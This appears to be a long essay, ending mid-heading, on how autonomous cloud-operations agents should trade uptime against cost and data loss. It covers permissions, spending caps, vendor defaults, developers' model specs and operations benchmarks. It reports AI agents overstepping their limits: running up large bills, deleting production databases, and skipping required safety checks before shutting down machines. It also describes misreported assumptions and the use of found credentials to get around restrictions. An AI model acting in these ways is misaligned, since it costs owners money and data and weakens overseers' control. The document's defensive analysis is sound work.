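Suppose an agent running a hobbyist's photo site may spend up to $40 an hour on extra servers. Automated traffic floods the site on the first day of the owner's two-week holiday, and the agent adds servers up to that limit to keep the site online. Each server is easy to remove and the agent never exceeds its hourly cap, but the bill could reach $13,440 by the time the owner returns. The site earns nothing, and the owner would happily have let it go down. As with the standing rule for the checkout servers, the agent also needs a limit on total spending, based on what the owner normally spends. If the site usually costs $5 a month, the agent could spend another $5 and then let it go offline.

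The first rule covers data exposure as well as loss because a leak, as in Google's contacts example, requires cutting off access rather than restoring service. The agent should do this without deleting the machines, because their logs may record who saw which data.

A suspected leak is harder. If one customer complains of seeing a stranger's order, the agent can switch off the order-history page and leave the rest of the shop open. That may be enough until somebody can investigate.

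An agent following this order will also overreact when work that nobody is waiting for stops. If a report runs out of memory and stops at 02:00 on Monday, an agent trying to restore service will rent a larger machine. But if the finance team doesn't read the report until Thursday, the agent should leave it stopped and mention it in the morning. It needs to check who uses the output and when. Nobody is waiting for a nightly backup either, but leaving it stopped puts data at risk.

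### Caution when the goal is incomplete

AI researchers have tried to build caution into planning itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated goal as evidence of what its designer wants, but mainly for the situations the designer had in mind. In its main example, a designer writes a goal for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. A literal-minded robot may drive straight through. The alternative robot considers which true goals could have led the designer to write the stated one:

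P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, original setting) × P(true goal)

The original setting had no lava, so the stated goal gives no evidence about whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The robot then assumes the most pessimistic plausible goal is the true one and chooses the route that does best under it, which goes around the lava.

A shop owner might have told an agent to keep a disk below 80% full at a time when the disk held only temporary files. If the shop has since moved its order logs there, the instruction isn't evidence that the owner would accept their deletion. The agent can conclude this without knowing whether the logs matter, because it only has to notice that they weren't there when the owner gave the instruction.

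Low-impact agents use a different method. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the agent's score:

score = progress on the task − weight × change in the ability to pursue other goals

The change is measured against what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. The agent would get a large penalty for deleting logs if any of the other goals depended on them.

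Both methods can make an agent do too little. A pessimistic planner may never take an unfamiliar step, because almost any such step would be a disaster under some possible goal. In the low-impact formula, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so the agent will let the database stop at 03:00 if the penalty's weight is high enough.

Comparing the outcome with the system's original state would count the outage as a change, but it could also lead the agent to prevent or undo changes that people want. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that takes sushi off a conveyor belt because a person eating it would be a change from the starting state. An operations agent that used this comparison might restart servers that their owner had shut down on purpose.

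The default order reduces the problem by having the agent assume the worst only about data, where mistakes are permanent. For everything else, the agent compares the likely losses from each option, and it counts an outage as a loss even when it did nothing to cause it.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the new edition requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that place a large burden on the user that the request does not naturally imply, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The model should also show users the tradeoffs between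 cost, speed and quality where necessary.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that when an action is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent that automatically pays invoices asks first if the bank details have changed.

These rules seem to let an agent add 100 GB to the shop's disk and explain why in its report, but require it to get permission before deleting the logs. The invoice example is less useful for a night like this one, because changed bank details are a classic sign of fraud and most bills can wait a day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples are like this, with several reasons pointing to the same answer, so they don't help a model learn what to do in difficult cases.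 An example in which waiting also did damage would be more useful.

The new edition also makes the rule on side effects a default that users can explicitly override. It used to be a root-level rule, which no user could override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he adds that Claude Opus found no practical difference. For tradeoffs, I think the change is right, because an owner who accepts the risk of faster work on a test database should be able to permit it. The change is less reassuring for customers, because their losses may also be side effects and someone else gives the permission.

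A related rule that remains at root level requires the model to treat side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when the task looks like a simulation. An agent that merely suspects it is working on a test system must therefore be as careful as it would be on a live one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the model to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. These principles are mostly prohibitions, such as those against helping to cause catastrophes, so the instruction was not meant for decisions such as whether a shop should pay for a larger disk.

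Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives more attention to the time lost by waiting, noting that stopping for human input can take a lot of time on a long autonomous job. It says Claude should look for ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and doing other useful work in the meantime. But Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This guidance is close to the default order but doesn't include the spending limit.

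*Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of a prompt for Claude Code, tells the agent to consider reversibility and blast radius, and to check with the user before risky steps, because "the cost of pausing to confirm is low". That is usually true when a developer is at the keyboard, but it is false at 02:45 when the disk will be full in 15 minutes.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page document as meant to keep people in meaningful control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the shop's agent had no permission to resize the disk but found a colleague's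 password that would allow it, the draft would require the agent to let the database stop rather than use the password. OpenAI's Spec also forbids getting around restrictions by indirect means, according to Mowshowitz.

The texts differ more on actions that nobody has forbidden or approved. Anthropic encourages its model to keep working through reversible choices. OpenAI bases the need for permission on how large and unexpected the burden is. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. An owner can more easily predict what a rule will permit, but good character may be more useful in situations no rule covers.

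None of this guarantees how an agent will behave in a given case. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Microsoft's draft code, meant to guide models from 2027, was still open for feedback when Woollacott (2026) covered it in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Developers have little independent guidance on writing these documents, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

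### Patching in a hurry: the November 2026 outages

People also have to choose between uptime and data. Digital Journal's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) reports that outages in the United States in November 2026 grounded flights, stopped cash machines and kept people from their Outlook email and iCloud photos. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages at banks and the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency to botched security patches. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week.

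AI models had been finding security flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams can't always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. An engineer could call it conservative either to wait for the tests, which protects uptime, or to install the patch tonight, which protects data.

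Some invented figures show how individually reasonable decisions can together make an outage likely. Suppose a bank has an untested patch with a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and three days of testing would remove that risk. Testing would then avoid an expected loss of $20,000. If a break-in would cost $50 million, the bank should patch immediately when the chance of one during those three days is above one in 2,500. The chance may well be that high for a serious flaw that attackers know about. But if the bank installs 100 such patches without testing, it has about an 87% chance of at least one outage, assuming the patches fail independently.

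Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. We can't check whether the outages were justified, because the companies had not clearly explained them when Forlini wrote, and nobody knows how many break-ins the patches prevented.

Engineers can sometimes install a patch on one server in twenty and watch it for an hour, with the old version ready to restore. They can also block outside access to the vulnerable feature until the tests finish. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". An agent that finds a serious flaw at 02:00 should therefore list those systems in its message. If nobody replies and it has permission to restrict access, it can block the vulnerable feature and leave the untested patch for the morning. If that feature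 is the login page, blocking it would shut out every customer, so it would be better to start by trying the patch on one server.

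## Limiting what a wrong choice can cost

An agent that reads the evidence, asks good questions and follows a sensible default will still sometimes choose wrongly. Its owner can set a limit on the harm in advance by restricting what the agent can do.

### Least privilege

The main principle is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the permissions their job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents that intend no harm. They also argued that a system should refuse anything nobody has explicitly allowed, and that a sensitive operation is safer if it needs two keys held by different people.

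Standards bodies have kept the principle almost unchanged. In its 2020 catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies it to both users and programs that act on their behalf. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns against "excessive agency" in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). The term covers tools an agent doesn't need, permissions broader than its task, and freedom to take high-impact actions without approval.

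AWS tells customers to give its operations agent only the read permissions an investigation requires, and to leave out any service their application doesn't use. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, says an agent must not work with its developer's standing access, because a single bad prompt could then bring down Google's services worldwide. The paper also says that no infrastructure tool should be able to take down production on its own, whoever uses it.

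Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A backup script runs the same commands every night, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs. An agent investigating a slow checkout page may need a restart, a larger disk or a rollback, and nobody knows which until the agent has investigated. The owner must either grant all three permissions at the start or grant one when the need appears.

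### Preferences the user never put into words

The permissions a user grants an agent can express preferences the user has never stated. Suppose an owner lets an agent run up to three extra servers at $0.50 an hour each, which limits spending on them to $1,095 a month. The owner hasn't said what saving a millisecond is worth, but has ruled out every plan that costs more. If the owner also withholds permission to delete storage, that puts protecting data ahead of saving money, because an unused disk will stay on the bill until a person removes it.

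InfoQ describes a three-person agency that lacked such a limit. Its AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month, until attackers stole access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in a day on Claude models. The agency had designed its chatbot to use Haiku, a small and cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100, but its keys worked for every available model. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have enforced the agency's preference for a cheap model even after the theft. The attackers could still have run Haiku in bulk, so the agency also needed a limit on usage.

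An agent shouldn't take broad access as a sign that the user is willing to spend a lot. The DN42 user gave an agent full access to an AWS account, probably because that was easiest, and certainly did not want to spend $6,531.

### A set-up, in order

The following order suits a team that is about to give an agent its first cloud credentials.

1. **A separate account for each agent.** InfoQ recommends this because the company can then forbid things in that account without affecting anyone else. An agent with no route into the production account can't delete what is there.
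2. **Short-lived credentials tied to one task.** Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, explains how Microsoft does this for Azure SRE Agent. The agent's tools receive a stand-in for the real credential, and a proxy outside the agent's environment makes the exchange. Each stand-in works once, for one operation at one destination.
3. **Read access first.** The agent can investigate and suggest repairs while people learn how good its suggestions are. This stage is useful in itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%.
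4. **No expensive machine types.** On AWS, a company can set a service control policy, a rule for a whole account that the agent's own permissions can't override. The policy can refuse any request for a large machine.
5. **Quotas.** Forbidding large machines doesn't stop an agent from renting 500 small ones, so it also needs a limit on the total.
6. **Deletion protection.** Many cloud databases have a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete them. The agent must not have permission to switch it off.
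7. **Backups the agent cannot delete.** These belong in another account, under credentials the agent never receives. At DataTalks.Club, the automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. Somebody should also practise restoring from the backups.
8. **Planning separate from applying.** The agent writes a list of changes, and a second step with different credentials applies exactly that list. Terraform can save a plan to a file for this purpose. Google requires every tool that its agents use to offer a dry run, which predicts the result and the blast radius before anything changes.
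9. **A second approver for production.** This is Saltzer and Schroeder's second key. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Cost Explorer outage.

A team that can't do all of this at once should start with the separate account and the backups. The account keeps most mistakes away from production, and the backups make the worst of the remaining ones recoverable. The last two steps slow down every change, and the second approver may get approval fatigue too, so these steps make the most sense for systems where a mistake would do serious damage.

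### Why a budget alarm comes too late

A monthly budget with an alarm can react too slowly to limit spending because it relies on billing data. AWS updates this data "at least once per day" and sends budget alerts at the same pace, so an alarm can come up to 24 hours late. That would have been too late for the DN42 user.

The record of what the agent created arrives much sooner than the record of what it cost. AWS CloudTrail logs requests to AWS services about five minutes after they are made, on average, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. A company can set an alert on the log entry for a new machine instead of waiting for the cost data.

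The DN42 bill shows how much the difference could be worth, if we assume that the agent spent evenly over 24 hours:

$6,531 / 24 hours = about $272 an hour

$272 × 10 minutes / 60 minutes = about $45

| Control | When it stops the agent | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large machine types | Before the purchase | $0 on large machines |
| Alert on new machines, with an automatic stop | After about 10 minutes | $45 |
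| The same alert, sent to someone who sleeps for seven hours | After 7 hours | $1,905 |
| Budget alarm based on billing data | After up to 24 hours | $6,531 |

The first ten minutes probably cost less than $45, because the agent duplicated its machines gradually. The figure also allows five minutes for the log and five for a program to shut the machines down. If the alert only sends an email, the saving depends on when somebody reads it.

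Creation alerts miss some kinds of spending. Sending data out of the cloud costs money without creating anything, and the log entry for a new machine is the same whether the machine will run for an hour or a year. Billing alarms are therefore still useful for catching small, steady waste. If an oversized server wastes $100 a month, noticing it a day late costs about $3.

AWS Budgets needs about five weeks of usage data before it can send an alert based on a forecast, so a new account made for an agent has no such warning at first. An alert on actual spending goes out only once per budget period, when the bill first reaches the threshold, so one threshold isn't enough. A budget can also stop machines automatically, but if they belong to an auto-scaling group, the scaling service starts them again. AWS advises adding a second action that removes the permissions the scaling service uses.

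### Caps that act before the money is gone

The creation log would not have caught the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour, because the agent created no machines. It was also spending at least $833 a minute, so even a response within ten minutes could have come after a loss of about $8,300. The company needed to count paid calls before they went out. At about $3.33 a call, a limit of 100 calls per job would have held the loss to about $333. Google requires rate limits and automatic "circuit breakers" of this kind for its agents, to stop runaway loops.

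Some providers now offer hard caps. Google Cloud has spend caps for AI services that pause usage within minutes of a customer reaching the threshold, although the customer still pays for any fixed commitments. AWS describes a spend limit that pauses a customer's resources when usage reaches it, and an optional control that stops new resources from launching about seven days before the customer would reach the limit. That early control wouldn't help against an agent like the one on DN42, which would have used up a $500 limit in less than two hours.

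Whoever sets a cap also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches it. Budget Controls for AWS, a free tool for beginners, can send an alert, stop resources or delete them. Stopping resources puts money above uptime, and deleting them may put money above data. Stopping is right for the hobbyist whose photo site could otherwise cost $13,440 during a holiday. For a shop on its busiest day of the year, it could cost far more in lost sales than it saves. The shop would do better to block purchases of more cloud resources and keep its existing servers running. Deletion is rarely a good response to overspending, because an owner can pay off a bill over several months but can't recreate lost order records.

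### What commercial agents may do alone

Buyers of a ready-made operations agent get the vendor's choice of defaults, and these differ more than the products' similar descriptions suggest.

| Agent | Default | Who approves changes | What it may change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Read-only; changes switched off | An operator, every time | Nothing in the customer's AWS account |
| Azure SRE Agent | Autonomous for incident plans and scheduled tasks; Review elsewhere | An administrator, in Review mode | In Autonomous mode, whatever its permissions allow |
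| Google's agent for databases | Investigates and recommends | Engineers | No repairs without approval |
| Google's AI Operator (internal) | Depends on the incident | An engineer, for critical operations | Repairs for minor incidents |

AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent, could only investigate and recommend until August 2026. According to AWS's *What's new*, actions that create or modify resources became available on 25 August but are off by default. When a customer enables them, AWS says, the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until someone approves. Since 2 December, according to AWS's *Document history*, operators have been able to run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it partway and roll back its changes.

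The permissions behind this are broader than the cautious defaults imply. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made set of permissions for the agent's changes, allows almost everything except services that manage identities, credentials and accounts. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, quotes AWS's explanation that these permissions are only a ceiling. For each change, the agent receives temporary credentials that allow an action only if it passes three tests:

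allowed = permitted by the role + on AWS's list of supported actions + approved by the operator

The agent also refuses to delete resources, even if the role permits it and the operator approves. AWS wants people to make deletions themselves, with their own credentials. This refusal would stop an agent from repeating the PocketOS deletion, but a customer who wants a second safeguard should still write a narrower role than the ready-made one.

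Microsoft gives customers more room for autonomy, and has changed its default. Incident response plans once defaulted to Review, and Microsoft described the global setting as the maximum autonomy for every plan. In the newer documentation, new incident plans default to Autonomous, and the global setting is a fallback for plans that have no mode of their own. A team that relies on a global Review setting should check the mode of each plan.

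Review mode also shows approval buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails and post messages without approval unless the team adds other controls. Permissions are a firmer limit, because even in Autonomous mode an agent with only read permission has to ask an administrator to authorise an operation such as restarting a service. Microsoft says the agent then returns to its own identity and doesn't keep the administrator's permissions.

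Mehta describes stricter limits, which Microsoft calls its "current production boundary". The agent can read without approval but needs approval to make changes, and the system blocks deletions. These limits don't match the Autonomous default in the documentation, so Mehta may be describing how Microsoft runs the agent on its own systems.

Google sells a narrower counterpart, the Observability Agent for databases, which engineers can reach through Gemini Cloud Assist. The agent investigates problems and carries out repairs that engineers have approved (InfoQ, 2026). Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist* page describes a broader assistant that investigates errors and recommends ways to cut costs.

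Google gives more freedom to AI Operator, the agent it built to handle its own incidents. The agent can fix minor problems alone, but a separate control system checks each action first. If the system finds a high risk or something unusual in production, it sends the action to an engineer, even if the agent could normally act alone. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action at once.

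None of these vendors describes a default for how much to spend on speed. They base approval requirements on an action's type or risk, so an administrator may have to approve a harmless restart while an autonomous agent picks an expensive machine without approval. AWS says operators see the operation, the target and the undo steps before they approve an action, but it doesn't mention a price.

Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode, watching for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that the team consistently approves. That is sensible only if somebody also checks how those actions turned out, because consistent approval may just mean that people have stopped reading what they approve.

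### What permissions cannot decide

An agent with permission to add servers must still choose how many. If its quota is ten servers and each costs $0.50 an hour, it can spend $730 a month on two or $3,650 on ten without breaking any rule. A lower quota reduces the most it can spend but doesn't help it find the right number.

Permissions also can't separate justified actions from unjustified ones of the same kind. In one of Mehta's cases, Microsoft had told an agent to shut down virtual machines and release their hardware, but only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Mehta calls this "Right authority, wrong action". Removing the agent's permission to shut down machines would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing its job.

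A limit that is too tight can block an urgent repair. In one test, Takayama removed a firewall rule to cut an application off from its database. AWS's agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule, but the system blocked the repair because it wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In a second test, the repair was on the list and succeeded after one approval. Similarly, the early stage of AWS's spend limit may stop a shop with growing traffic from launching new servers while it is still a week away from its limit.

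If the agent had no permission to enlarge disks, the shop with the filling disk would lose $1,200 in sales overnight to avoid a $10 purchase. The owner could prevent this by approving small enlargements in advance, for instance up to 100 GB a week, and keeping the ban on anything larger.

Access also tends to spread beyond those it was meant for. Crane never meant to grant the permissions that the PocketOS agent got from a stray token. In another of Mehta's cases, an agent came across a customer's password, copied it into its report and saved it in its memory with a reminder to leave it alone. The password was then in two more places where nobody would think to change it. When several people share an agent, a junior employee without access to production could also ask it to make a change there. Microsoft's answer is to give the agent no more authority than the person asking has.

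Many companies keep a powerful account for emergencies, because the usual permissions may be too narrow when everything is failing. If an agent can use that account, no limits apply just when the evidence is most confusing and a mistake would do the most harm. During a severe outage at Google, engineers can instead stop all of the company's agents from acting alone. A smaller company can reserve its emergency account for people and let the agent request permission for one operation at a time, expiring within the hour. If no person is available to grant it, the agent will sometimes have to let a service stay down.

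### Access failures and judgment failures

Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to a misconfigured role. On this view, most agent incidents are ordinary permission mistakes, and the remedy is to fix the permissions.

The cloud-cost consultant Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Amazon credits AI when things go well and blames human error when they don't. He also doubts that peer review will work as a remedy, because it needs experienced engineers and Amazon has laid off thousands of employees. His article is a polemic about Amazon's public relations and adds little evidence about why Kiro deleted the environment. But he draws attention to a second case, one of Amazon's retail incidents, that fits the access explanation badly. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documents. Amazon called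 the cause of this incident unrelated to AI. Restricting the tool's access to production wouldn't have helped, since the engineer made the change.

A practical way to classify an incident is to ask whether narrower access would have prevented the loss, and whether a careful engineer with the same access would have avoided it. For DN42, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the answer to both is probably yes, so the two views don't really conflict there. A ban on large machines would have stopped the DN42 agent, and so would briefly considering that the network was a hobby project. For the virtual machines, only the second answer is yes, because the agent needed the permission for its job.

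Mehta accepts both sides of this. Microsoft expects better models to make mistakes rarer, but not to reduce the damage when one happens. To see how the two remedies interact, suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of 1,000, costing $10,000 each time. Suppose also that its permissions block an urgent repair in one job out of 500, costing $1,200 each time.

| Remedy | Mistakes, per job | Blocked repairs, per job | Total |
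|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Better judgment, half as many mistakes | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Permissions that cap each mistake at $500 | $0.50 | $2.40 | $2.90 |
| Both | $0.25 | $2.40 | $2.65 |

In this example, the permissions save more than better judgment does. Once they are in place, halving the number of mistakes saves only another 25 cents a job, while most of the remaining cost comes from repairs the agent wasn't allowed to make. Better judgment can still help with those, because an owner who trusts the agent to recognise urgent, harmless repairs can loosen the limits that block them.

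Microsoft is trying to build this into the approval step. A guard outside the agent's reasoning scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Low-risk actions with fresh evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Such a guard should have stopped the shutdown, since two of the five checks were missing. But the guard can also be wrong about what counts as low risk or good evidence, which Mehta describes as the least settled part of the design.

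A company preparing to deploy an agent should still address its access first, because the company can change a permission the same day but can't retrain the model. After an incident, it should also examine the agent's judgment. If Microsoft had recorded the shutdown only as a permission problem, it might have removed the permission without noticing that the agent had relied on a memory in place of two missing checks.

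## Testing and training the judgment

Before a company loosens an agent's permissions, it needs to know how well the agent chooses among the actions it is allowed to take. Several benchmarks now test agents on broken systems, but they mostly measure whether the service works again.

### What operations benchmarks reward

These benchmarks run a copy of an application, break it on purpose, and let an agent diagnose and repair it. They differ in what they accept as a repair. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) states that an agent should fix the problem without causing faults elsewhere, though its automatic check is simpler. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines success as clearing the alert that started the incident. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks that the original fault is gone and that the system is healthy. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues,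 2026) compares these rules and proposes a stricter one.

| Benchmark | A repair passes if |
|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up |
| ITBench | The alert clears |
| SREGym | The fault has gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | The service performs well under traffic, the repair survives a restart, protected data is intact, and the agent stayed within its permitted scope |

In Incident-Arena, traffic continues for three minutes after the agent finishes, while a program measures latency and errors. The program then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. An agent fails if it empties a queue to make a backlog disappear. The best of ten combinations of model and harness passed 64.3% of its attempts. In some areas, automated systems are still much worse than people at making safe repairs. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which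 human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Even the strictest of these checks can't distinguish a lucky guess about priorities from a good decision. Suppose one agent clears a latency alert by adding a server at $100 a month, without looking for a budget. Another adds the same server after reading in the owner's notes that the owner would gladly pay $100. Both agents pass, because the benchmark in effect assumes that every owner wants the service restored whatever it costs. If only six in ten real owners would have wanted the server, the first agent would be wrong for the other four, but its score would not reflect this.

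Some of the benchmarks include priorities, but only ones that every owner shares. In one SREGym problem, two faults occur at once. One makes users' requests fail and the other affects only a monitoring service, so the agent should recognise that the first matters more. ITBench comes closest to testing decisions about money. Two of its original 94 scenarios concern cloud spending, and Jha, Arora and colleagues also score the repair on its hourly cost and efficiency. In one scenario, a badly configured autoscaler has started more copies of a service than it needs. Nobody wants those copies, so the agent can remove them without knowing what the owner would pay for speed. Agents resolved neither scenario, though in the later, published version of *ITBench* they resolved 25.8% of a larger set.

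### Checking that a missing detail matters

To test how an agent handles a gap in its instructions, researchers need a gap that affects the outcome. Pu and colleagues' LHAW creates such gaps in fully specified tasks that agents can already do, at least in part.

1. A language model marks each piece of information in the task that someone could remove. It rates how critical the piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, each at 0, 0.5 or 1. The most promising pieces have the highest value of criticality × (1 − guessability).
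2. The model deletes one or two pieces, or replaces them with vague wording such as "the file".
3. Agents attempt the incomplete task several times, and the team compares how the attempts end.

The third step guards against bad guesses in the first by classifying each gap according to how agents' attempts turn out. If every attempt fails, the gap is outcome-critical. If some succeed and the results vary, it is divergent. If the agents reliably reach the right result, it is benign. A fourth group of variants is discarded, because removing a detail sometimes creates a different task that still makes sense. For example, "Find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", and an agent that lists everyone has completed that task correctly. In one set of office tasks, Pu and colleagues generated 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.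 Their final benchmark has 285 variants from three sources.

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase can make a harder test than deleting it. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption about what "the file" meant, but could notice that something was wrong when the file name was missing.

This method would probably classify a missing tradeoff weight as benign, because agents can rent the server and finish the task every time without knowing what the owner would pay for a faster page. Priorities therefore need a different check. A scenario is useful only if two plausible owners would want different actions. If one owner would pay $1 per millisecond saved and another would pay $5, the checkout page scenario passes at 80 requests a second, where they disagree about renting the second server, but fails at 95, where both want it.

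### A test with hidden priorities

The missing test would change the owner and keep the logs, tools, prices and wording of the request the same. It could use the checkout page that slows down at 02:00. One owner would lose $2,000 if the page stayed slow until morning, and the other would lose $50.

Some versions would also contain evidence of what the owner wants, such as a budget, a change log note or an incident review, and this evidence should sometimes be out of date.

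| Evidence in the files | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| Clear and recent | Follows it without asking |
| None | Asks if the answer is worth more than its price, and otherwise picks the option with the lowest expected loss |
| Old, or about another system | Gives it some weight, and asks if the stakes justify a question |

In the versions without evidence, the agent sees the same thing for both owners until it asks. A guess that suits one owner will fail the other, so running both versions shows when an agent succeeded only by luck. The versions with clear evidence test for the opposite fault, asking for something the agent could have read.

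In LHAW, a language model plays the user, answers only questions about the missing detail, and tells the agent to use its judgment on everything else. To simulate an owner's priorities, it would be safer to store the owner's weights as numbers, let ordinary code work out which of the offered options the owner prefers, and use a language model only to put the answer into words. If the agent asks how much a millisecond is worth, the simulated owner should reply as most real owners would, with something like "I don't know, what would it cost me?" If the agent offers two options with prices, it should get a useful answer. Some of the simulated owner's replies should arrive late or be wrong.

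The agent also needs to know, at least roughly, how much a question burdens the user. Pu and colleagues showed that information about the user affects how often a model asks. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. They did not quantify that burden, and left doing so for later work.

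### Scoring by regret

The score for each case adds what the agent's choice cost the owner to what its questions cost:

score = regret + price of questions

A lower score is better. Suppose a test has ten cases with no evidence in the files. Eight are like the checkout page, where an answer is worth $16, and two are like the one-year commitment, where an answer is worth $10,500. Each question costs $60. An agent that doesn't ask makes the choice that is best on average, which is to rent the servers and decline the commitments. Its average regret then equals the value of the answer it didn't get.

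| Strategy | Price of questions | Average regret | Total | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | $600 | $0 | $600 | 100% |
| Never ask | $0 | $21,128 | $21,128 | 54% |
| Ask only about the two commitments | $120 | $128 | $248 | 68% |
| Ask only in the eight checkout cases | $480 | $21,000 | $21,480 | 86% |

The last column shows why the test shouldn't simply count correct choices. The agent that asks only about the checkout cases gets 86% right but does more harm than one that never asks. The best strategy gets 68% right, because it accepts eight guesses that would do little harm if wrong.

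Luck can still distort the result if each case has only one owner. An agent that always declines the commitment has no regret when the owner didn't want it, which happens 30% of the time. It would have no regret in both cases 9% of the time and look excellent. The test should therefore run every case with both kinds of owner and weight the results by how common each kind is.

The two commitments also account for nearly all the money, so an agent could handle every small decision badly and still get a good total. Reporting small and large decisions separately avoids this. Permanent data loss also needs its own line, since any dollar figure for a shop's lost orders would be mostly the test designer's opinion.

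Calculating regret is harder on a live system than in a table because an agent may do something the designer never listed. The designer can handle this by scoring results instead of actions. The test measures how much the agent spent, how fast the page became and how long it was down, then applies the owner's weights to those measurements. Incident-Arena's tools already take some of these measurements. If an agent finds a fix that scores better than any the designer knew of, that fix becomes the new standard for the best choice.

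### Overreach, honesty and rewording

A low regret score isn't enough if the agent broke rules to get it, for instance by opening a private mailbox to find the owner's budget. Incident-Arena's safety checks are a good model for catching this, because they compare the agent's changes with a permitted list and fail any repair that goes outside it. The test for priorities would need to check what the agent reads in the same way.

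The agent's final report should also match the records. A program can compare the amount the agent said it spent with the bill, and the changes it listed with the system's log. Assumptions are harder to check, but a person or a second model can look for whether the report identifies guesses as guesses. For example, if the agent guessed that the owner puts speed first but wrote that this preference was "clear from the logs", the report is false even if the agent rented the right servers.

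Rewording a request tests whether the agent bases its choice on the evidence. "Checkout is slow" and "customers say the checkout page takes forever" reveal the same priorities, so the agent should make the same choice for both. "Checkout is slow, but watch the bill" adds that the owner cares about cost, so the choice should sometimes change. A designer could write five neutral versions and two informative ones, then count how often the agent changes its choice when it shouldn't and how often it fails to change it when it should. The designer could also check that the choice stays the same when the options are listed in a different order.

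The test should also include healthy systems, because an agent that always spends a little money when someone complains would do well on a test with only real faults. Fu and colleagues describe a diagnosis benchmark with 195 cases where nothing is wrong, though their own benchmark has no such cases.

Good test results justify giving an agent only as much freedom as it had during the test. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that an agent should get more authority only when tests at that level of authority show recovery and acceptable side effects. If a person approved every change during the test, the results don't show what the agent would do without approval.

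### Why rewarding completion teaches guessing

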